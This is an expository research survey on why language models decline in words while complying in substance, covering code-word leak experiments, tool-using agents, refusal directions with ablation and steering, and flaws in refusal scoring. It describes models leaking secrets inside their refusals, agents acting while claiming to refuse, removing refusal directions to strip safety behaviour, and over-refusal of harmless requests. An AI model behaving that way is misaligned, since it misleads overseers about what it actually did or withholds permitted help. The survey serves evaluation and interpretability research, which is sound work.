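# Why language models refuse in words while complying in substance

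## What the failure is and how a model produces a refusal

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it to decline requests for help with causing harm, for private data, and for anything the operator of the service has told it to keep back. A refusal has two parts. The refusal phrase is the wording in which the model declines, for instance "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Withholding means leaving the requested content or action out of everything the model outputs, whatever the model says about it. Most readers take the phrase as a sign that the model has withheld the content, and they are usually right, but sometimes the model declines a request and fulfills it in the same response.

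Suppose an operator tells a model that the code word is "heron" and must never be revealed. A user asks for the code word, and the model replies, "I can't tell you that the code word is heron," which reveals it while refusing to. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, a study of how to control AI agents that handle commercial data, ran 895 adversarial trials in which the model's context already contained a protected value. The final answer leaked the value in 52 trials, and 27 of those 52 answers were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. The leaks clustered in a few of the nine set-ups, and three set-ups never leaked at all, so the proportion doesn't reliably indicate how a typical model behaves.

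### Forms of the failure

In the heron reply, the model gives away the content while explaining its refusal, so it never switches from declining to helping. In other replies the switch is obvious. In *WILDGUARD*, a tool for classifying exchanges with language models, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) call this "refusal then compliance", where a response declines first and then gives what the user asked for. With the code word, it might read, "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron." They told annotators to count this as compliance, along with "disclaimer compliance", where the model wraps full help in warnings ("Please keep this to yourself: heron"). *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a response as a refusal only if it contains none of the requested information.

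Models also act through tools, which are outside programs such as a browser or a mail client. A model with a mail tool could write "I can't share the code word" and, in the same turn, email it to the user. Anyone reading only the chat window would see just the refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages. Of the calls the models made to the tool on harmful requests, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn.

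A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also leak information in that reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test much like the heron case, with 500 scenarios in which a model may release a piece of information only to a user who gives the right password. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash revealed almost nothing in its answers to users without the password, but the summaries of its reasoning, which Google's interface returned along with the answers, often contained the password. Other models leaked the password in the answer itself. Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, did so in 36% of its replies to unauthorised users, and GPT-4o in none.

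It is hard to decide how strictly to read "absence". Sam and colleagues searched for the exact string, as did Mu, Chen and colleagues in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), which includes a test scenario with a secret key. Mu and colleagues point out that if the password is "Open Sesame", an answer containing "open sesame" passes because the capitalization differs. A model can also reveal a secret without writing it out. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A model whose word was "lighthouse" wrote about a man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but the researchers could still detect traces of the number in other things the models wrote. Most of the failures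 that matter here are cruder, and anyone who looks in the right channel can see the content or the action. But a model that avoids the word "heron" while describing a tall grey wading bird has still revealed most of the secret.

A model can also withhold content without refusing in words. Some of those eight models denied having a secret code, which withheld the number without declining to give it. Rao and colleagues describe a "redirecting refusal", in which the model steers the conversation elsewhere. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models turn down harmful requests, reports that a safety filter outside the model blocked 2% of requests, so the user received nothing from the model.

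### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of steps:

P(reply | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

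A model uses its own earlier words to predict what comes next, just as it uses the user's. Once the heron reply reaches "the code word is", both the grammar and the code word's appearance a few lines above make "heron" a likely continuation. To avoid the leak, the model must either never begin that clause or be influenced enough by its earlier refusal to make "heron" unlikely. Opening with "I can't" protects the secret only to the extent that training has made the secret less likely after such openings.

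The model generates a tool call by the same process, as a sequence of tokens in a set format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, and it has no particular habit of refusing. They then teach it to refuse, usually by combining two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. In training from rewards or preferences, the model produces answers, people or a scoring model judge them, and training makes the favoured kind more likely. OpenAI's guidance, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), limits a typical refusal to one sentence with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability. A refusal that short would leave out the explanation in which the model revealed "heron". In practice, most refusals are longer. Of those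 in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no explanation.

In a simple use of the supervised method, Mu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 475 examples in which a user asks the model to break a rule and the model answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." Training raised the score of one model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, from 4.31 to 10 out of 10 for respecting prohibitions when users directly asked it to break them. On a harder set of adversarial requests, of a kind not included in the training examples, its score rose from 4.62 to 9.61. The scores measured whether the model broke the rule, regardless of how politely it replied, so teaching the phrase did make the model withhold more often here. Mu and colleagues call the set-up idealised because the training examples closely resembled the easier test.

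It is less clear what the model learned, because every target answer contained the phrase and then ended without giving the content. A model that had learned to withhold the content would fit those examples perfectly, and so would one that had learned to apologise and stop. The two would behave differently only in situations the examples did not cover, for instance when the model apologises and then keeps writing.

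The heron example differs from a harmful request in that the ban on revealing the code word comes from an instruction in the prompt, whereas a model declines to help with violence because of its training. A model may be good at one kind of refusal and not the other. Mu and colleagues found that the official chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had trained for safety, followed the rules in their test worse than the corresponding base models did. The code word is a safe stand-in for refused content, but it cannot settle how models treat content they were trained to regard as harmful.

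### Looking inside the model

Outputs alone cannot show whether one control or two lie behind a refusal, so much of the evidence comes from the model's internal state. Between reading a token and predicting the next, the model passes information through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it:

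new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention fetches information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small network, works only on the current position. After the last layer, the model turns the resulting list of numbers into scores for the possible next tokens.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space, and many researchers suppose that properties such as sentiment, truth or harmfulness vary along particular directions in that space. The usual way to find such a direction is to take the difference in means. In a residual stream of only two numbers, two requests for the guarded word might put the model in the states (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two requests for an ordinary word might put it in (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying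 each state by this direction, number by number, and adding the products gives the state's score along it.

| Request | State | Score along the direction | State after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded word, first wording | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Guarded word, second wording | (6, 4) | 6.8 | (1.92, −1.44) |
| Ordinary word, first wording | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Ordinary word, second wording | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) |

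A rule that labels every score above 4.5 "guarded" sorts all four requests correctly. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the internal state. Steering adds the direction to a state. Adding (3, 4) to the ordinary request at (1, 2) gives (4, 6), the same state as a guarded request. Ablation subtracts the part of the state that lies along the direction. As the last column shows, each guarded request then has the same state as an ordinary one, so later layers cannot tell them apart.

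In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal states separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the fixed formatting tokens that follow the user's request. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best produced refusal when added and best removed it when ablated, provided it changed little else. Ablating that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Researchers still compute this refusal direction in nearly the same way.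 *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, while the newer work compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. A difference in means captures whatever separates the two groups, so how the prompts are grouped determines what the direction represents. Neither comparison isolates withholding, because an ordinary refusal includes both the refusal phrase and the withholding. Isolating it would require comparing refusals that leak the requested content with refusals that do not.

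A probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Steering, ablation and activation patching test whether it does. Activation patching copies a piece of internal state from one run into another. For example, researchers might run the model on "Tell me the guarded word" and on "Tell me the longest word", then copy the state at a single layer and position from the first run into the second. If the model now starts to refuse the innocent request, the copied state carried something that causes refusal. Researchers often measure how much more likely the patch makes "Sorry", relative to "Sure", as the first token of the answer. This measure is convenient and precise, but it covers only the start of the answer, so a patch that produces "Sorry" may not make the model withhold what was requested.

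### The stages of a refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides refusal into three stages and uses them to compare how different kinds of harmful fine-tuning damage a model. The model first detects that the instruction is harmful and converts this into an internal signal to refuse. It then turns the signal into a refusing tone in its first few tokens, such as "Sorry". Finally, it completes the refusal, keeping to that tone and leaving out unsafe content.

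On this account, the heron reply succeeds at recognition and at the opening but fails at completion. The failure is easy to overlook because a test that checks only the opening words misses the completion.

But the completion stage involves more than one task. Leong and colleagues describe it as both staying free of unsafe content and adding material, such as the reason for the refusal or an alternative suggestion. These tasks can conflict, because giving a reason means talking about the thing refused. The model that explained its refusal about the code word leaked the word in its explanation. A model can therefore keep up a refusing tone without keeping the content out, even if the two usually go together.

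The stages also leave out action. They describe the course of a text reply, but a tool call does not have to follow that order. In the mismatched responses that Nawal and colleagues recorded, the model declined in words after it had issued the call. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that tools change the refusal itself. Across models, refusal rates fell when tools were available, and fell again when the model was to act with them. Tool calls therefore need a separate check, alongside recognition, opening and completion. Checking only the tool call would not be enough either. Mistral 7B would look safe by that measure because it called Nawal and colleagues' tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call.

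### What separate control would mean

The claim that a model controls the phrase and the withholding separately is testable. If it is true, the phrase should sometimes appear without the withholding, as in the heron reply, and the withholding should sometimes appear without the phrase, as when a model changes the subject. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injury for evidence that each of two functions can fail while the other stays intact. It should also be possible to intervene on the model to change one without changing the other.

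On their own, the two behavioural predictions are fairly weak evidence of separate control, because other causes can produce both kinds of mismatch. A single refusal signal that starts strong and fades during the reply would produce the phrase early and the leak late. A model that withholds without declining may just have failed to detect that it had the code word.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the intervention. Suppose a model told to keep the code word "heron" secret says "I can't" in 90 of 100 conversations and leaks the word in 30. If researchers add a direction to its internal state and the model still says "I can't" 90 times but leaks the word only 5 times, that would be good evidence that the control over content is distinct from the control over the phrase. Finding a second direction that changes how often the model says "I can't" without changing the number of leaks would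 complete the evidence for two controls. If every intervention tested changed both figures together, a single control would be the simpler explanation.

Such a result needs to show a larger effect than an equally large push in a random direction, because any large push to the internal state disturbs a model. Nawal and colleagues made this comparison throughout. The model must also still work, because a model that produces gibberish leaks nothing. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), steering could remove nearly all unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths where the models' harmless tool use collapsed or their output degenerated.

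Written refusal and tool calls may also share a control only in part, and how much they share may differ between models. When Nawal and colleagues steered seven models along a direction for written refusal, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests changed in four. In one it fell by 71.4 percentage points more than under steering in a random direction, and in another it rose by 11.9. That spread fits neither a single shared control nor two fully separate ones.

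Even if the direction for the phrase is perpendicular to the direction for the withholding, this does not show that there are two mechanisms. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and for the random directions in Nawal and colleagues' comparisons it stayed between −0.06 and 0.06. Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other. In the two-number example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so ablating the first leaves the score along the second unchanged at that layer. But a later layer may read the first direction and write the result along the second, and then removing the first changes the second from that layer on. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows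 that this happens and proposes a stricter standard called representational independence, under which two directions count as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across the layers. The paper identifies several refusal directions that meet this standard, which is evidence against the idea that a single direction controls refusal.

Different directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering with each one produced a similar trade-off, in which the model refused more but also declined more harmless requests (over-refusal).

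How similar two refusal directions are does not reliably show whether a model will behave the same way in both settings. In three of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, the refusal directions computed from text and from tool use were aligned. The researchers concluded that in those models the tool setting suppresses a shared refusal signal, and that tools have no separate circuit. Even so, how often a model refused in text poorly predicted how safely it used its tools.

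## How refusals are counted and how often words and content disagree

A refusal rate depends on what researchers count as a refusal. Some search the response for stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't". Others give it to a second language model, called a judge, and ask whether the first model refused, or how much useful content it delivered. These methods mostly agree on ordinary refusals but can differ on a response like "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron." A phrase search counts this as a refusal, while a judge asked about the content counts it as a leak.

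### Searching for phrases

Searching for set phrases is quick and works well on a model that always declines in the same words. GPT-4o comes close, with 72% of its refusals that gave no reason being identical in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. But the wording changes from one model to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A search for "Sorry" that caught nearly every GPT-4o refusal would therefore miss almost all of GPT-5.3's. Experiments that measure refusal by the probability of "Sorry" as the first token have the same problem.

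Researchers can add phrases to the list, but a longer list also matches more responses that aren't refusals. The list that Rao and colleagues tested includes "September 2021" and a sentence reminding the user to use any code or information responsibly. A response that helped in full and ended with that reminder would count as a refusal. They compared this list with GPT-4 as a judge on 449 responses, of which 178 were refusals. On F1, a score out of 100 that drops for both missed refusals and false alarms, the list scored 71.0 and GPT-4 scored 98.1.

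### Scoring what the response delivers

Phrase search also overstates how often attacks on a model succeed, because it counts any response without a refusal phrase, even nonsense, as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a condition with a success rate of 96.0% by phrase search and 2.7% by a judge that also rated the content.

That judge followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how useful a response is to someone seeking forbidden information. A judge model first reasons in writing about how well the response addresses the request. It then decides whether the model refused, and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

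score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. To test the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses for harmfulness, then took the median rating for each response and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. On average, phrase search scored responses 0.484 higher than the human raters did. A judge that checked only whether the model had refused scored them 0.354 higher, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 higher. StrongREJECT was therefore much more accurate than the other two methods for its intended purpose.

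But it is less reliable for responses that decline and then help. Suppose the judge rates "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron" as fully specific and fully convincing. If it also records no refusal, the score is 1 × (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If it counts the opening as a refusal, the score is 0, whatever follows. The table applies the three methods to several responses about the code word, assuming each method has access only to the written reply.

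| Response | Search for "I can't" | Judge asked whether the model refused | StrongREJECT score | Did the model withhold the word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share that." | Refusal | Refusal | 0 | Yes |
| "I can't tell you that the code word is heron." | Refusal | Could go either way | 0 or 1 | No |
| "I can't share that. Now, the code word is heron." | Refusal | Could go either way | 0 or 1 | No |
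| "Please keep this to yourself: heron." | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | 1 | No |
| "Shall we talk about something else?" | Not a refusal | Probably a refusal | About 0 | Yes |
| "I can't share that," while emailing the word to the user | Refusal | Refusal | 0 | No |

Searching the reply for "heron" would classify every row correctly except the email, but this works only because the secret is a known string. Harmful advice can take any wording, so a judge has to assess it. Judges can also mistake a wrong answer for a real disclosure. If the model replied "The code word is stork", a judge that didn't know the real word might well find the answer specific and convincing.

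### What the labels include

A judge's instructions strongly affect whether it detects a response that opens with a refusal but then gives the requested content. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, told their judge to count a response as compliance if it expresses concern but still gives the requested content. Rao and colleagues gave their human annotators a similar rule, but they asked GPT-4 to choose between "answer" and "refuse", which leaves no obvious label for a response that does both.

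Their guide for annotators also counts as a refusal any selective refusal, where the model helps with part of the request and declines the rest. It doesn't count plain compliance, refusal then compliance or disclaimer compliance as refusals, nor other responses such as an answer hidden in a story or a poor attempt to help. Responses that comply with reservations are hard to classify automatically. Most of the types of response that an early version of Rao and colleagues' classifier mislabelled were compliant ones with caveats or warnings. They had GPT-4 write more examples of these types for the training data.

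A selective refusal can be labelled a refusal even though it gives the user part of what they asked for. Suppose a user asks for two secret words, and the model gives one and declines to give the other. Under this guide, the response is a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would count it as partial compliance, a class for responses that deliver a recognisable part of what the user asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "partial compliance" for a vague and general answer with no refusal phrase, and treats it as a way of refusing. So rates of partial compliance from different papers may not measure the same thing.

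Refusal labels can also change a model's behavior if developers use them in training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to sort responses by a written rubric, then rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful. The rubric's "partial refusal" label could cover both a response that gives half of what the user wanted and one that declines and then gives everything. If the second kind earned the reward for refusing, training would encourage the harmful answers it was meant to prevent.

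### How often current models comply

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* scores each response by the content it delivers, regardless of whether it is worded as a refusal. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and 68 from a collection of real conversations. Four of the 16 models were repeats of others in the set, run with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.5 labelled the 3,200 responses, after matching human labels on 95 of 100 test cases.

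The models complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% partially. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. Models withheld what the user asked for in 95% of responses about violent crime, but in only 47% of responses to requests for specialised advice.

None of these figures measures how often models refuse in words and then comply. A response that says "I can't" and then provides everything counts as full compliance, the same as one that helps without hesitation. If it provides only part of what was asked, it counts as partial compliance, which also includes incomplete answers from models that never declined. The researchers noted that what models say they will do often differs from what they do, but they coded the wording only of responses that did not comply. The 664 responses that complied fully or partially therefore have no label showing whether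 the model first declined. The researchers have released their data, so someone could search those responses for refusal phrases.

Some of the responses labelled non-compliant may contain leaks too. In one of the examples used to instruct the judge, a user asks for malicious code. The model says it can't write code, then outlines how a developer would build the program. The example counts as non-compliance because the user wanted code and got an outline. Under Rao and colleagues' guide, it could easily count as refusal then compliance. In the main study, 39% of non-compliant responses contained a substantive alternative to what the user had asked for. Many of these alternatives are probably harmless, such as advice on securing one's own account, but the non-compliant label doesn't separate them from outlines like the one for the malicious program.

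### Scoring agents

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks, plus variants, for models that act as agents using simulated tools. Its main measure, the harm score, comes mostly from fixed checks on the tool calls. If the task were to email out the code word "heron", the agent might earn credit for calling the mail tool, using the right address and including "heron" in the message.

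A separate judge checks all the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent sometimes declines after it has already used several tools. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a task counts as refused if the judge finds a refusal at any point. An agent could therefore send the email, write "I'm sorry, I can't share the code word," and receive both a full harm score and a refusal. Anyone who reported only the refusal rate would count that run as safe. The benchmark would also exclude the run when measuring how well agents perform on tasks they don't refuse.

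Nawal and colleagues separate words from actions by labelling only the written part of each turn. A turn with only a tool call contains no written refusal but still counts in the total. If a model answered 40 of 100 harmful requests with a bare tool call and declined 45 of the other 60 in writing, its written refusal rate would be 45%, not 75%. A low rate can therefore mean that the model often acted without writing anything. A separate count is needed to show how often it refused in writing and made a tool call in the same turn.

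### How often a refusal comes with the content

No one appears to have published how often current models, in ordinary text conversations, decline a harmful request and then fulfil it. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports partial compliance in 1 to 2% of GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's responses to altered prompts, but a response can count as partial compliance without opening with a refusal. In 3% of Lee and Lee's trials, the refusal quoted the protected value, but those trials were adversarial and concerned a secret in the prompt.

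Souly and colleagues' comparison with human raters allows a rough estimate for older models. Phrase search gives a response 0 if it finds a refusal phrase and 1 if it doesn't. It can score a response lower than the human raters did only if it finds a refusal phrase in something they considered at least partly harmful. On average, its scores differed from theirs by 0.580 in one direction or the other, and were 0.484 higher overall. So the overestimates and underestimates add up to 0.580, and the overestimates are larger by 0.484. The underestimates must then contribute:

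(0.580 − 0.484) / 2 = 0.048

If the raters had rated every such response fully harmful, these responses would make up about 5% of the 1,361. If they had given each one 0.25, the lowest rating above zero, the share would be about 19%.

This is a loose estimate, since both averages have a margin of error of about 0.03. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial and one of the four models, Dolphin, had been modified to remove its safety training. Some matches may not have been real refusals, since a stock phrase can turn up anywhere in a long answer. Still, the estimate suggests that refusal phrases and harmful content appeared together in a noticeable share of those responses.

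### How scoring can bias an experiment

A scoring method that misses the failure can make an ineffective safety measure look like a success. Suppose a model openly complies with 60 of 100 harmful requests and properly refuses the other 40. After new training, it begins every response with "I can't help with that" but still provides the harmful content in the same 60 cases. A phrase search, or a study that looked only at the opening words, would show refusals rising from 40% to 100%, even though the number of harmful answers hadn't changed.

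Phrase search would also miss an improvement if training stopped the model from adding the requested content after its refusals but left the refusal phrases unchanged. Content scoring alone would catch the improvement, but it couldn't show whether the refusal phrases had changed too. To test whether a model controls refusal phrases and content separately, researchers need to label every response for both.

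"Refusal rate" can have more than one meaning even within a single paper. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models refuse more when they notice they are being tested. On SORRY-Bench, they counted partial help as compliance even if it came with disclaimers. On AgentHarm, they followed the benchmark's rule, which counts a whole run as a refusal if any message in it is a refusal. A model that declined and also helped would therefore be counted as complying on SORRY-Bench but as refusing on AgentHarm.

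Labelling content is also harder than labelling refusals. Rao and colleagues had three people label each response in their test set and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful.

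## Whether recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

A single internal signal might both identify a request as harmful and cause the model to refuse it, or a separate process might then determine whether the model refuses. If the processes are separate, a model could comply with a request it has classified as harmful, or refuse one it has classified as harmless.

### One direction for refusal

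Arditi and colleagues supplied the starting point with their refusal direction, r, the difference between a model's average states on harmful and on harmless instructions. They added r to the model's state x only at the layer it came from. They removed it at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer could write it back. With r̂ standing for r scaled to length one, the two operations are:

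adding: x becomes x + r

removing: x becomes x − (x · r̂) r̂

The 13 models came from five families, and their developers had trained some on example answers and others on preferences. Both operations worked on all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one company's way of teaching refusal.

Arditi and colleagues scored answers for refusal and safety. The refusal score depended on whether an answer contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For the safety score, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. When they removed the direction and gave the models 100 harmful instructions, both scores fell, so the models used fewer refusal phrases and produced more unsafe content.

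Adding the direction is a weaker test of whether the model withholds what the user wanted. The instructions in that experiment were harmless, so a reply would count as safe whether or not it helped the user, and only the search for refusal phrases could show an effect. That search would have counted a reply that apologised and then listed the benefits of yoga as a refusal.

Gemma 7B did leave out the benefits of yoga when it called yoga dangerous. The added direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model decline, and the model then wrote a reason that suited a refusal. The way Arditi and colleagues found the direction can't settle this, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so the difference in means reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

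### Harm at one token, refusal a few tokens later

To separate recognising harm from refusing, researchers need requests that the model wrongly accepts or wrongly refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. They then examined the models' internal state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting, or template, tokens that follow it. They chose these positions because deleting the template tokens could stop a model from refusing a request it would otherwise refuse, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

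At each place, the model's states for harmful instructions it refused formed one cluster, and its states for harmless instructions it accepted formed another. Zhao and colleagues checked which cluster was closer to the model's states for the instructions it misjudged.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
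| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, with no further input from the user, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

The result at the template token is not very surprising, since the model computes the first word of its answer from that state. The result at the instruction token is more informative, because even when the model went on to help with a harmful request, it had represented that request much like the harmful ones it refuses. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions changed this representation very little, and that some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

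The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1, so the two were close to perpendicular. Yet adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them. Counting refusals therefore couldn't show whether the two directions had different functions.

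### The judgement-flipping test

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because the correct response to a harmful request is now an agreeable word. Their slides give the outcomes for one harmful and one harmless request.

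| Request | Change to the internal state | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

If the refusal direction worked by making requests seem harmful, adding it should have made the model answer "Certainly" more often. Instead, the model answered "No", even for the request it had just called harmful. The harmfulness and refusal directions push the answer to the same question in opposite ways, which is much better evidence that they differ than their cosine similarity is.

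Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering along the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. The test supports this less well, because the unsteered model already answered "No" about the cake. If the direction simply favours the word "No", it would hide any change in judgement. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B" with their meanings swapped half the time, would make a better test.

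In a public discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that a model which answers "No" has answered the question, whereas real refusal would mean declining to answer it. The reader argued that if steering along the refusal direction mostly yields "No", the direction may not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" was mainly a description of what the direction does. They said it may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words with a refusing sense, and they thought it an open question whether models have any internal concept of declining beyond producing such words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The researchers hadn't run that experiment, but they expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes give an answer like "No".

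If the direction only promotes refusing words, then adding it to a model meant to keep the code word "heron" secret would make "I can't tell you" more likely but would not otherwise help keep "heron" out of the rest of the sentence. Arditi and colleagues' removal experiment doesn't rule this out. Removing the direction suppressed the refusal phrases and released unsafe content, but removing a purely verbal signal could do both, because a model that doesn't begin by refusing will usually begin by answering and then carry on.

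The judgement-flipping test has had mixed results when other researchers have run it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a rerun of the Llama test with a random direction of equal size as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The evidence for the causal claim is stronger for Qwen models than for Llama-3.1-8B.

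### Harm recognition during the answer

Both of Zhao and colleagues' directions come from the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at both the prompt and the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They first recomputed the two prompt directions at every layer, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28. The directions are closely related in the middle of the network but less so towards the end, so a single cosine reported for a whole model can be misleading.

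For the answer, Chua and colleagues averaged the internal state over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text. Call the average for refusals R, for harmful answers H, and for ordinary answers to harmless prompts B. Before scaling each direction to length one, they defined:

harmfulness in the answer = H − B

refusal in the answer = R − H

The prompt and the answer each give one harmfulness direction and one refusal direction. At layer 12, all four lay close to one shared axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but both harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to both refusal directions. The same structure appeared in five model families.

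The harmfulness direction from the prompt closely matched the one from the answer, which suggests that token position doesn't fully explain why the harmfulness and refusal directions differed in the earlier work. Zhao and colleagues had taken those two directions from different token positions, so they might have differed only for that reason.

Chua and colleagues also studied adversarial prompts that had succeeded in making the models comply. For some of these, the model showed no sign of registering harm while it read the prompt, but its state moved along the harmfulness direction as it wrote the harmful answer. They conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it produces it. For two of the three kinds of adversarial prompt they tried, the refusal signal also rose during the answer, but the model kept answering. They suggest that the signal came too late to change the answer.

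The geometry at layer 27 limits what "recognises" can mean here. If the two answer directions are perpendicular, then:

(R − H) · (H − B) = 0, so R · (H − B) = H · (H − B)

Because the measured directions were nearly perpendicular, the average refusal would score about the same along the harmfulness direction as the average harmful answer. Both kinds of text follow a harmful request, so the direction may track the subject of the conversation. It would then not distinguish an answer that withholds the harmful content from one that provides it.

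The refusal direction in the answer distinguishes refusals from harmful answers, but the two differ in both wording and content, so the direction could reflect either. Chua and colleagues also obtained the harmful answers from a model whose refusal direction they had removed, so R − H may partly reflect that intervention. An average over 32 tokens gives little information about a reply that refuses for a paragraph and then provides the harmful content.

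### Many kinds of refusal

Models also refuse when no one is at risk, such as when a user asks a text-only model for a photograph or sends a question too incomplete to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes such cases among its 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions for these 11 kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety and policy refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

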